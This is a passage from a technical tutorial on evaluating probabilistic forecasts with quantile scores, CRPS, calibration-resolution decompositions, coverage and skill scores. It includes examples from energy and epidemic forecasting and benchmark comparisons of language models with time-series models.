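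The table also shows why a plain average gives little weight to the far tails. The levels below 5% and above 95% make up a tenth of the range but contribute only 2% of the perfect forecast's score. Mistakes there also add little to the average. If a forecaster reports 1.64 as the 99% quantile, outcomes exceed it 5% of the time instead of 1%. This raises the expected score at that level by 40%, from 0.027 to 0.037, but raises the mean over the Hub's 23 levels by only about 0.2%. Reporting a median that is off by 0.23 raises the mean by about the same amount. A hospital that plans its beds from the 99% quantile would care far more about the tail error.

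### The levels that organisers choose

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 used one of the densest grids of quantile levels. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 581 participants from 61 countries competed in four tracks, covering electricity load, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. According to the Hyndsight blog post *Global energy forecasting competitions*, contestants had to submit the 1%, 2%, … 99% quantiles for every time period. The organisers averaged the quantile score over all 99 levels and all periods. In the load track, contestants forecast every hour of the following month, so one 30-day forecast contained 71,280 numbers.

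With 99 evenly spaced levels, the mean quantile score is close to half the CRPS. For a perfect normal forecast, the mean score is 0.285 and half the CRPS is 0.282. A grid of nine levels leaves a larger gap because it omits the levels below 10% and above 90%, where scores are small. Nine levels are still a common output of time-series foundation models, neural networks trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones without further training.

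The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 levels are closer together in the tails than in the middle. Bracher and colleagues note that this gives slightly more emphasis to the widest intervals than the CRPS does. The four outermost levels make up 17% of the grid, while the levels beyond 2.5% and 97.5% make up 5% of the range from 0 to 1. Scores in the tails are small, so the extra weight there makes the WIS of a perfect normal forecast 11% lower than its CRPS. For a count forecast with mean 60, Bracher and colleagues found that the WIS and the CRPS follow nearly the same curve as the outcome varies, so the WIS can reasonably stand in for the CRPS as long as nobody ranks one team's WIS against another team's CRPS.

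Weighting each level by half the distance between its two neighbours, with 0 and 1 as the outer limits, removes most of the discrepancy. The Hub's 1% level then has a weight of 0.0125 and its 30% level a weight of 0.05, and the weighted score of the perfect normal forecast is 0.281. Another approach is to draw a smooth or piecewise-linear distribution function through the quantiles and compute its CRPS, but this requires an assumption about the shape beyond the outermost quantiles, which matters when the outcome lands there.

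### When some forecasters supply only a median

Comparison is even harder when some forecasters cannot supply every quantile level. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *WHATIF-BENCH*, where they compared language models with time-series foundation models. The benchmark has 37,665 tasks built on simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the forecaster sees the past values of a series and of the variables that drive it, such as a pump's setting, and predicts how the series will respond when those variables change again.

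The seven foundation models gave nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The language models gave only the median, because asking them for many quantiles made their output too long and caused formatting errors. The longest tasks run 864 steps ahead, so nine quantiles would mean 7,776 numbers. Ashok and colleagues therefore scored the language models only at the 50% level, which they say puts these models at a disadvantage.

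For a standard normal outcome, a perfect median scores 0.399, worse than the 0.309 average for nine perfect quantiles. Repeating the median at all nine levels would still score 0.399, because the levels average 0.5 and the mean quantile score is then half the absolute error. Scoring a language model on its median alone therefore treats it as if it were certain of that value.

Ashok and colleagues report how much each model typically reduces error compared with a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. They report this for both the mean quantile score and the absolute error of the median, and comparing the two reductions directly measures what the quantiles add to the median forecast. They divide both errors by the magnitude of the series so that series on different scales can be pooled.

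| Model | Error reduction, all quantiles supplied | Error reduction, median only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high reasoning effort) | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning effort) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| TiRex-2 | 46.7% | 36.5% |

The foundation models gain 6 to 10 percentage points from their quantiles, while the language models gain nothing because they supplied none. The language models led despite this handicap, which makes their lead more convincing. On the median alone, Claude's advantage over t0-gamma is 14 points instead of 8. The comparison doesn't show whether the language models could have given good quantiles, which matters most where forecasts are hardest. When the driving variables moved beyond the range seen in the history, Claude's error reduction fell from 84.8% to 50.3%.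 A good forecaster would widen the distribution in such cases, but a score at the median doesn't reward this.

### Weights for the tails or the centre

Each quantile level corresponds to a user with a certain ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost, like the baker at 75%, so a plain average over levels gives all these users equal weight. Organisers who have particular users in mind can weight the levels differently.

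Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, propose two ways of weighting the CRPS, one of which multiplies the quantile score at each level by a weight v(τ) before averaging. The weight (2τ − 1)² stresses both tails, τ(1 − τ) stresses the centre and τ² stresses the upper tail. On a grid of nine levels, the 10% and 90% levels together contribute 13% of the perfect normal forecast's score without weighting and 40% with the weight (2τ − 1)². That weight is zero at the median, so an organiser who cares about the median would need to score it separately.

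The other way is to put a weight w(x) on the outcome scale, inside the threshold form of the CRPS. With a weight of 1 above 21.8 °C and 0 below, only thresholds above 21.8 °C count. Allen and colleagues show that this is the same as replacing all forecast values and outcomes below 21.8 °C with 21.8 °C and then computing the ordinary CRPS. This replacement is the whole-distribution version of the transformations g from the previous section and of the six-month cap in the product example.

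On a day with a high of 19 °C, the five-quantile forecast above scores zero under this weighting, because all its quantiles and the outcome become 21.8 °C. On the same day, the score would penalize a forecast with a 90% quantile of 24 °C. It therefore still penalizes false alarms, which it must do to remain proper.

Both methods are proper because the organiser fixes the weights before the outcome is known. Weighting each day's score by what happened that day, for instance by counting heatwave days more heavily or scoring only those days, makes the score improper. According to Allen and colleagues, if the organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the distribution G does best to multiply each outcome's probability under G by its weight, rescale the results to add up to 1, and report that distribution instead.

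Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a heatwave, and heatwave days count nine times as much as other days. The weighted probabilities are then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for a heatwave and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for no heatwave, so the best report is a 50% chance. If the organiser scores only days with a high above 21.8 °C, the best report is the forecaster's distribution given that the high is above 21.8 °C. Its median is about 22.9 °C, although the forecaster believes the median high is 18 °C.

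When newspapers and researchers ask who "got it right" after a disaster, they compare forecasts largely on cases in which an extreme event occurred. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) criticise comparisons of weather models that use only such cases, because these comparisons favour models that predict extremes more often. They used threshold-weighted scores, which also include the ordinary days.

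They compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on forecasts from 2020, using about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs for each variable and lead time. Each model gives a single value, so they first converted these values into distributions with the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The ranking stayed largely the same as the threshold rose, even up to record-breaking values, so the tail-weighted and unweighted scores mostly agreed.

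### When quantiles cross

A forecaster may submit a 75% quantile that is lower than the 50% quantile. This often happens when a model estimates each level separately, since nothing forces the estimates to be in order. One can still compute the mean quantile score, but the 50% interval may have a negative width.

Sorting the submitted values into increasing order repairs the forecast, and under equal weights it never makes the score worse. Suppose the 50% quantile is 20 and the 75% quantile is 18. If the outcome is 25, the two scores are 2.5 and 5.25, for a total of 7.75. After swapping the values, the scores are 3.5 and 3.75, for a total of 7.25. If the outcome is 10, swapping lowers the total from 7 to 6.5.

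The gain is 0.5 in both cases. Swapping two crossed quantiles lowers the total score by the difference in levels times the difference in values, here 0.25 × 2, whatever the outcome. This is because the quantile score can be written as max(q − y, 0) − τ(q − y), and the swap leaves the sum of the first terms unchanged, so only the products of τ and q change. An organiser can therefore sort every submission without worsening any forecaster's score. This is no longer guaranteed when the levels have unequal weights, because the sum of the first terms can change too.

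Modellers can also try to prevent crossings. *Smooth Pinball Neural Network* (2017) trains one neural network for all levels on a smoothed version of the quantile score, and chooses the network's starting weights to avoid crossings. It tests the method on the wind data from the 2014 energy competition. If a model will be used again, preventing crossings is better than repairing them, because frequent crossings suggest that the model's estimates are noisy, and sorting hides the crossings.

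### What the average hides

A mean over levels can conceal opposite trends at different levels. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a clear case of this among language models. They ran an open-source strategy game, Freeciv, with AI players, froze each game at some turn and wrote a report of its state. Models then forecast the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of quantities such as a nation's treasury, territory or population at several later points. Merrill and colleagues computed a CRPS from each set of quantiles.

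They measured each model's general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on standard benchmarks, and then calculated the rank correlation between ability and forecast accuracy across 28 models. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when more capable models tend to forecast better. It was +0.67 at the nearest horizon and −0.42 at the farthest (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02), where more capable models tended to forecast worse.

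Merrill and colleagues repeated the analysis at each quantile level for the four of the six quantities that often shrink during a game. At the 90% level, the correlation fell from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the farthest, while at the 10% level it stayed roughly flat. The more capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow the growth in the data but kept their lower quantiles in place. When growth stopped, their upper quantiles were far too high.

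The penalty on the 90% quantile is only 0.1 per unit when the outcome is below it, but this error can still matter a lot because compounding growth can put the quantile very far above the outcome. If the outcome is 60 and the forecast 10% and 90% quantiles are 40 and 2,000, their scores are 0.1 × 20 = 2 and 0.1 × 1,940 = 194. The far tails contribute little to the average when outcomes are roughly normal and forecasts are roughly right, but neither condition held here.

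To find out what triggers the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. They gave the models 60 steps of the rising phase as bare numbers. More capable models again did worse (correlation −0.62). In a control with linear growth and the same kind of drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). The combination of accelerating growth and a sudden drop therefore appears to cause the effect, since a drop alone did not.

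Merrill and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level, and got the opposite result. More capable models did better on the Brier score, with a correlation of +0.45. The same reversal appeared when they turned the five-quantile forecasts themselves into yes/no forecasts at a single threshold, so it was not caused by the models answering yes/no questions differently. For the four quantities that often shrink, the correlation was +0.50 with these yes/no forecasts and −0.50 with the CRPS of the original forecasts at the farthest horizon.

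The threshold form of the CRPS explains how this can happen. The Brier score at one threshold cannot exceed 1, however far the forecast is from the outcome. Suppose the threshold is 100, the outcome is 60 and a model gives a 30% chance of exceeding 100. Its Brier score is 0.09 whether its 90% quantile is 200 or 20,000, but its quantile score at 90% is 14 in the first case and 1,994 in the second. The CRPS includes the Brier scores at all the thresholds between 100 and 20,000. Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluations of language models report a score of this kind, or Brier scores at a range of high thresholds, alongside the usual yes/no results.

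The effect is this large because errors are measured in the original units. On a logarithmic scale, which also gives a proper quantile score, those two penalties would be about 0.12 and 0.58. A few huge overshoots could then no longer dominate a model's average, and the ranking of models might change. The right scale depends on the user. Someone who orders vaccine doses pays for each surplus dose and may prefer the original units, while someone who wants to know whether an epidemic will double or grow tenfold may prefer the logarithm.

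Merrill and colleagues also found the reversal in real data, using weekly measles counts from 1,339 outbreak seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. At the 90% level the correlation was +0.63 two weeks ahead and −0.44 sixteen weeks ahead. The more capable models had higher upper quantiles, which were closer to the peaks of severe seasons but scored worse on the more common routine seasons. Averaging over seasons hides this difference, just as averaging over levels hides the difference between the tails. The measles result is stronger evidence than their results for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, because they chose those three cases knowing that a reversal had occurred.

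The 28 models differed in ability, but also in other ways, including which company built them and how that company trained them. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, allowed a more controlled comparison. On the artificial epidemics, both greater size and the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the long-range forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. The most capable model in the main sample was Claude Opus 4.6, so the results describe models available up to early 2026. The results also depend on the type of series, since influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot much less than measles outbreaks do, showed no reversal.

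## How the score rewards calibration and sharpness

Suppose the outcome is standard normal, and a forecaster issues a normal distribution with the right centre and standard deviation s. The CRPS in its random-draw form, distance to the outcome minus half the distance between draws, then has an expected value of

√(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π.

Increasing s raises the penalty from the first term, because the forecast's draws tend to land farther from the outcome, and the reward from the second, because the draws lie farther from each other. The penalty minus the reward is smallest at s = 1, the true standard deviation.

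| Forecast of a standard normal outcome | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| The single value 0 (s = 0) | 0.798 |
| Right centre, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.610 |
| The true distribution | 0.564 |
| Right centre, standard deviation 2 | 0.656 |
| Right standard deviation, centre wrong by 1 | 0.835 |
| Half the variance foreseen, calibrated | 0.399 |

Halving the forecast's standard deviation raises the score by 8%, and doubling it raises the score by 16%. A forecast must be about 2.8 times too wide before it scores as badly as a single value with no spread. An error in the centre of half a standard deviation raises the score by 12%, and an error of a whole one raises it by 48%. If the centre is wrong by 1, widening the distribution to a standard deviation of 1.5 lowers the score slightly, from 0.835 to 0.808.

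The last row of the table describes the ideal forecaster from the introduction, whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.71. Both these forecasts and the true long-run distribution are calibrated, but these forecasts score better because they are sharper.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Forecasts are *auto-calibrated* if, on all the days when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The outcome then behaves like one more draw from the forecast, so its average distance from a draw equals the average distance between two draws. The formula for the expected CRPS reduces to half that distance, which depends only on the forecast, so auto-calibrated forecasters rank purely by sharpness. For an auto-calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation s, the expected CRPS is s/√π, or 0.564 when s is 1 and 0.399 when s is 0.71.

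Gneiting and colleagues stated their principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration as a conjecture, and left open which kind of calibration it needed. Pohle reports in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) that Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for auto-calibrated forecasts. Tsyplakov doubted that the result was useful in practice, because it applies only to forecasts that are perfectly auto-calibrated.

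Calibration on average over all days is not enough to make a sharper forecast better. In a special case of a construction by Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome has mean 0 every day, with a standard deviation of 1 on odd days and 0.25 on even days. On odd days a forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5, and on even days the same mixture at half the width. These forecasts are too narrow on odd days and too wide on even days, but the errors cancel exactly, so over all days 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 90% below the 90% quantile, and so on. The forecasts are also sharper than the true distributions, with an average variance of 0.39 against 0.53. The CRPS still favours the true distributions, which average 0.353 against 0.361 for the forecasts.

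### Hamill's forecaster

The meteorologist Thomas Hamill devised the introduction's example of a forecaster with three students to show how little the frequency check can prove. In the version that Gneiting and colleagues simulated, the first student's distributions are centred 0.35 higher than the ideal forecaster's, on the scale used here, and the second's are centred 0.35 lower. The third student's distributions have the right centre but a standard deviation of 0.92 instead of 0.71.

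| Level | Outcomes below the quantile: student too high | Student too low | Student too wide | All days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 4% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 96% | 78% | 95% | 89.9% |

Every student is wrong, but the overall frequencies look almost perfect. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that no level is off by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Overall calibration (also called unconditional calibration) requires the right frequencies over all cases. Conditional calibration requires them within groups that a user could identify beforehand, such as winter days or days with a high forecast. Hamill's forecaster is almost calibrated overall but is not conditionally calibrated.

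The scores do detect the errors. In the table below, the coverage comes from the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, and the widths and expected scores are on the scale where the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The "unfocused" forecaster is the one with the randomly shifted mixture from the Murphy diagram example.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Expected CRPS |
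|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 2.33 | 0.399 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 2.56 | 0.434 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 2.60 | 0.447 |
| Long-run distribution | 90.7% | 3.29 | 0.564 |

Another overall check is to average all the forecast distributions and compare the result with the distribution of outcomes. Hamill's forecaster fails this check, because the averaged distribution is about 9% too wide. But some bad forecasters pass both checks. Gneiting and Resin (2023) give an example with three possible outcomes in *Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation*. Their forecaster gives one outcome, the favourite, a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and the favourite changes from day to day. When the first outcome is the favourite, the second occurs 10% of the time and the third 40%, though the forecast gave 25% to each. The forecaster's other errors offset these exactly in both checks.

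### Splitting the score into width and misses

A forecast can score badly for several reasons, so evaluators split the score into parts to see which ones apply. Bracher and colleagues split the weighted interval score (WIS) into three sums, one of interval widths, one of penalties for overprediction (the outcome was below the interval) and one of penalties for underprediction (it was above). The median has no width, so its whole error counts as either overprediction or underprediction.

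In the temperature example, with a high of 23 °C, the WIS was 3.38 degrees. The widths of the 80% and 50% intervals contribute 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.76. The high was 1.2 degrees above the 80% interval, 3.0 above the 50% interval and 5.0 above the median. The distance from the median counts half, so underprediction contributes 1.2 + 3.0 + 2.5 = 6.7. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.70 for width and 2.68 for underprediction.

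Bracher and colleagues describe the two components as representing sharpness and calibration. The penalties represent calibration only loosely, because even a perfect forecast has them. The next table splits the score into these components for some of the forecasts above, using intervals at all levels so that the WIS equals the CRPS.

| Forecast of a standard normal outcome | Width | Underprediction | Overprediction | Expected CRPS |
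|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.234 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.564 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.610 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.467 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.656 |
| Centre too low by 1 | 0.234 | 0.575 | 0.027 | 0.835 |

When outcomes are roughly normal, the true distribution gets about 59% of its score from penalties. A larger share suggests that the forecasts are too narrow or off-centre, and a smaller share suggests that they are too wide. A large gap between the underprediction and overprediction penalties suggests bias, though over a short period a few unusual outcomes may cause it.

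Bracher and colleagues applied the split to two models from the 2016/17 FluSight challenge, which forecast influenza activity one week ahead. KCDE estimates the distribution from similar past situations, and SARIMA is a seasonal time-series model. Their intervals had similar widths, but SARIMA had larger penalties and so a worse score, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE. SARIMA would have looked better on coverage alone, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes while KCDE's contained all of them. Both models' coverage was too high at that level, and KCDE could probably have scored even better with narrower intervals.

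### Splitting the score into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty

The other decomposition measures how much the forecasts' information is worth and how much the forecaster loses by misstating it. Allan Murphy devised it in 1973 for the Brier score, and Bentzien and Friederichs extended it to the quantile score in 2014. It compares the forecaster's mean score at one level with two others:

- the score of a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each forecast quantile by the quantile that outcomes actually had on days with that forecast;
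- the score of a constant forecast, which uses the quantile of all the observed outcomes on every day.

The score of the constant forecast is the *uncertainty* term. It depends only on the outcomes. The constant's score minus the recalibrated score is the *resolution*, also called discrimination, and it is large if the forecasts distinguish days with different outcomes. The forecaster's own score minus the recalibrated score is the *miscalibration*, which meteorologists call reliability, although a high value is bad. Therefore

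mean quantile score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Suppose a forecaster knows the state of the atmosphere but submits the centre of the distribution as the 90% quantile. The expected score is 0.282. Recalibration would add 0.91 to each forecast and reduce the score to 0.124, so the miscalibration is 0.158. The constant forecast scores 0.175, which is 0.051 more than the recalibrated forecast, and this difference is the resolution. Because the miscalibration exceeds the resolution, the forecaster scores worse than the constant forecast despite having useful information.

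The constant forecast is the distribution of the observed outcomes. It is a kind of climatology that nobody could have issued beforehand, because it uses the outcomes being scored.

The same split works for every proper score and every consistent one. Pohle uses it to extend the sharpness principle to forecasters who are not calibrated, showing that minimising the expected score is the same as jointly maximising resolution and minimising miscalibration. The two goals can conflict. Suppose a forecaster reads the state of the atmosphere from an instrument whose errors have 1.5 times the variance of the state itself. If the forecaster takes the readings at face value, the expected CRPS is 0.657, worse than the 0.564 of the long-run distribution. With the same information, the forecaster can lower the score to 0.505 by shrinking each reading to 40% of its value and raising the forecast's standard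 deviation from 0.71 to 0.89.

A *reliability diagram* shows where the miscalibration arises. For the 90% level, the evaluator groups days by their forecast and plots the observed 90% quantile of each group against that forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated forecasts, and points above it indicate forecasts that were too low. The forecaster who submits the centre as the 90% quantile would have a line parallel to the diagonal and 0.91 above it. A line flatter than the diagonal means the forecasts vary too much, as they do when a forecaster treats noisy readings as exact.

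Pohle applied the decomposition to economic forecasts. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters' mean forecasts of inflation and growth showed no sign of miscalibration, so their sharp drop in accuracy between the current quarter and the next came from a loss of resolution. The Bank of England's quantile forecasts had considerable resolution at short horizons for most quantile levels, but at longer horizons resolution fell towards zero and miscalibration often rose. The Bank's forecasts were also better in the lower part of the distribution than in the upper part.

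### Bins and isotonic regression

The recalibrated forecast is hard to estimate because forecasts given as decimals rarely repeat exactly. The traditional remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins of similar values and take the observed quantile in each bin.

Small bins make the recalibrated forecast look too good, because the observed quantile fits the outcomes it was computed from. If a bin holds ten normally distributed outcomes with the same perfect forecast, their observed 90% quantile scores on average 12% better on them than the true quantile does. The evaluator would then report miscalibration equal to 12% of the perfect forecaster's score and overstate the resolution by the same amount. With 100 outcomes in each bin, the error is about 1.5%. With one outcome per bin, the recalibrated score is zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration.

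Large bins cause the opposite problem. If all days share a single bin, the recalibrated forecast is the constant. The resolution is then zero, and the ideal forecaster's miscalibration at the 90% level is 0.124 − 0.175 = −0.051. Results between these extremes depend on the number of bins and where their edges lie.

Isotonic regression avoids choosing bins by hand. It assumes only that the observed quantile does not fall as the forecast quantile rises, and finds the recalibrated values with the best score under that condition. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used it in 2021 for yes-or-no events, and Gneiting and Resin extended it to quantiles, means and other quantities. The procedure sorts the days by forecast and merges neighbouring groups wherever their observed quantiles are out of order. The example below applies these steps to five days of median forecasts.

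| Forecast median (°C) | Observed high (°C) | Recalibrated median (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 17 | 15 | 15 |
| 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 22 | 22 |

The second and third highs, 16 and 15, are out of order, so the procedure merges those days and gives both the smaller median of the pair, 15. The mean quantile score at level 0.5 is 0.7 for the forecasts, 0.1 for the recalibrated values and 1.1 for the overall median, 16. The miscalibration is therefore 0.6, the resolution 1.0 and the uncertainty 1.1. Miscalibration and resolution cannot be negative with this method, because the recalibrated values have the lowest mean score of any sequence that satisfies the ordering condition, and the original forecasts and the constant both satisfy it.

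Five days are far too few, however. Three of the four groups contain a single day, so the recalibrated score of 0.1 mostly reflects overfitting. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, recommend at least about 500 effectively independent cases for this kind of estimate.

The method also fails when the ordering is wrong, as with a forecaster who gets the sign of the state backwards. A full recalibration would reverse the sign and recover all the information, but isotonic regression cannot reverse the order. It gives this forecaster a resolution of zero and counts any score in excess of the constant forecast's as miscalibration. Allen and colleagues, who include this example, argue that such forecasters are unlikely in practice.

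The score for a whole distribution can be decomposed by splitting the quantile score at every level and averaging the parts. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) object that this evaluates each level separately rather than the forecast as a whole. They instead apply isotonic regression to the complete distributions. They compare the result with older methods on a 52-member ensemble forecast of rain at Frankfurt Airport, one day ahead. The forecast's mean continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 0.75, and the uncertainty component was 1.21.

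| Method | What it recalibrates or checks | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersbach | Overall rank of the outcome among the ensemble members | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Brier score based | Probabilities at each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Quantile score based | Quantiles at each level separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic | Whole distributions, assuming an ordering | 0.34 | 0.80 |
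| Candille–Talagrand | Each distinct distribution separately | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Miscalibration accounts for between 11% and 100% of the same forecast's score, depending on the method. The 100% figure again comes from having only one outcome per bin. The isotonic value can never be lower than the threshold and quantile values, because the isotonic method tests a stricter kind of calibration. Readers therefore need to know the method behind a figure such as "miscalibration 0.18" before comparing it with another study's.

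The isotonic approach can order two distributions only if one has higher quantiles than the other at every level. The quantile functions of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, even if only far out in a tail. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut the distributions off outside a range that contains all the outcomes, chosen so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth.

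Allen and colleagues split the interval score partly because intervals are easier to order. One interval ranks above another if both its ends are at least as high. Nested intervals cannot be ordered, so this way of splitting the score has fewer useful cases when many pairs are nested. For one of the eight forecasting methods tested on 433 school test results, only 51% of pairs could be ordered, which is probably why its resolution and miscalibration were both high.

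### What coverage and width miss

Researchers often check that prediction intervals have the right coverage and then prefer the shortest. Allen and colleagues tested this practice on 90% intervals for the use of a bicycle-sharing system in Washington, D.C. (2,178 cases) and the number of comments on Facebook posts (8,190 cases). Some of the intervals came from conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust intervals until they cover the right share of outcomes overall.

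| Data and method | Coverage | Average length | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, quantile neural network | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Bicycles, conformal version | 90% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Facebook, quantile neural network | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Facebook, conformal version | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Facebook, local random forests | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |

On the bicycle data, two methods had the same coverage and the same average interval length, but one scored 18% worse, so its misses must have been larger. On the Facebook data, the shortest intervals scored 42% worse than intervals with nearly the same coverage. Shorter intervals guarantee a better score only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated. The miscalibration term was above zero for all eight methods on both datasets, although their coverage was close to 90%.

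### Ties with opposite causes

A single score can reward both calibration and sharpness, but different forecasts can receive the same score. For example, the following three forecasters all have an expected CRPS of 1/√π, or about 0.564. The first always issues the long-run distribution. The second knows the state of the atmosphere and forecasts the centre of the distribution for that state as if it were certain. The third also knows the state but gives a standard deviation of 2 instead of the correct 0.71.

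| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Width part | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 80% |
| Knows the state, no spread | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0 | 0% |
| Knows the state, far too wide | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.467 | over 99.9% |

The first forecaster needs better information, the second needs wider distributions, and the third needs narrower ones. With the right spread, the second and third would both score 0.399. Miscalibration and resolution distinguish the first forecaster from the other two, but the width part is needed to distinguish the second from the third. An organiser who only has to choose today's forecast can treat the three as equal under this score, but one who plans to fund improvements or combine the forecasts should not.

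### When to report coverage as well

The Stateline wind forecasts show how coverage can add to a score. For May to November 2003, Gneiting and colleagues compared the regime-based and autoregressive methods described earlier with a simple forecast centred on the latest observation.

| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
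|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-based | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-based method's 90% intervals had coverage furthest from the target, but they were the narrowest, and the method had the best score in all seven months. If it were no better than the autoregressive method, it would beat that method every month only once in 128 times. Ranking the methods by coverage would therefore have been a mistake. Coverage was still useful, because the autoregressive method's 55.6% showed that its central intervals were too wide. Gneiting and colleagues attribute part of that method's problems to a variance that did not follow rapid changes in how predictable the wind was.

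Coverage should be reported with the score whenever someone will act on a particular quantile level, for example when a hospital plans its beds from an upper quantile. It is also needed before anyone corrects the forecasts and when two forecasters have similar scores. It matters less when the only task is choosing between existing forecasts and the score already reflects the user's costs.

The figure should show each end of the interval separately. A 90% interval with all its misses above has the right total coverage, but its upper end is a 90% quantile instead of a 95% one. Coverage by group, such as season, place or size of forecast, can reveal errors that cancel overall, as with Hamill's students. Each group needs enough cases, because the coverage of a perfect 80% interval typically varies by chance by about 6 percentage points with 50 independent outcomes and about 2 with 500. The average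 width should appear next to the coverage, since a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution also has perfect coverage.

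## Why scores are compared with a reference forecast

A mean quantile score has the units of the outcome and grows with the outcome's variability, so it is hard to interpret alone. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies every temperature score by 1.8 without changing the quality of the forecasts. When the outcome is normal, a forecast that matches its true distribution scores 0.282 standard deviations, averaged over all levels. If a town's daily high varies unpredictably around 18 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, that forecast scores about 0.85. A score of 3 would be very poor, because giving 18 °C at every level every day scores about 1.2. For a bakery whose daily sales have a standard deviation of 100 loaves, a score of 3 would be excellent, since a forecaster could reach it only by predicting about 99% of the variance in sales.

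Forecasts measured in the same unit can also differ in difficulty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that some places and seasons are easier to predict than others, so scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. A forecaster in a calm climate may score better than a more capable one in a stormy climate.

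### The skill score

Meteorologists deal with this by comparing each forecaster with a simple reference forecast of the same outcomes. In its general form, the skill score is

(forecaster's mean score − reference's mean score) / (best possible score − reference's mean score).

The best possible quantile score is 0, so for quantile scores and the CRPS this becomes

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / reference's mean score).

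The units cancel, and so does the optional factor of 2, provided both scores use the same convention and the same levels. A value of 0 means the forecaster did as well as the reference. A positive value gives the proportion by which the forecaster's score was lower, so 0.25 means 25% lower than the reference's score. A negative value means the forecaster did worse. The next table applies this to some of the forecasters from the previous section, with the long-run distribution as the reference.

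| Forecaster | Expected CRPS | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.399 | 0.29 |
| Hamill's | 0.434 | 0.23 |
| Long-run distribution (the reference) | 0.564 | 0 |
| Takes noisy readings at face value | 0.657 | −0.16 |
| Single value with no spread | 0.798 | −0.41 |

Skill scores are asymmetric. A forecast with half the reference's score gets +0.5, one with double the reference's score gets −1, and there is no lower limit, so a very bad forecast for one series can dominate an average of skill scores.

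A reference should be reproducible, available at forecast time, and simple enough to need no expertise. If outsiders cannot recompute it, they cannot check the skill score. If it uses data that arrived later, as the constant forecast in the uncertainty term does, nobody could have issued it at the time. If an expert keeps improving it, a forecaster whose work has not changed will appear to lose skill. JWGFVR defines skill as accuracy relative to a forecast that is generally unskilled, such as random chance, the latest observation or climatology.

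### Why averaging daily ratios is improper

Computing a skill score for each day and then averaging the results makes the score improper. Dividing each day's score by the reference's score for that day gives the most weight to outcomes that the reference predicted well. As in the heatwave example, the forecaster then does best by shifting probability towards those outcomes.

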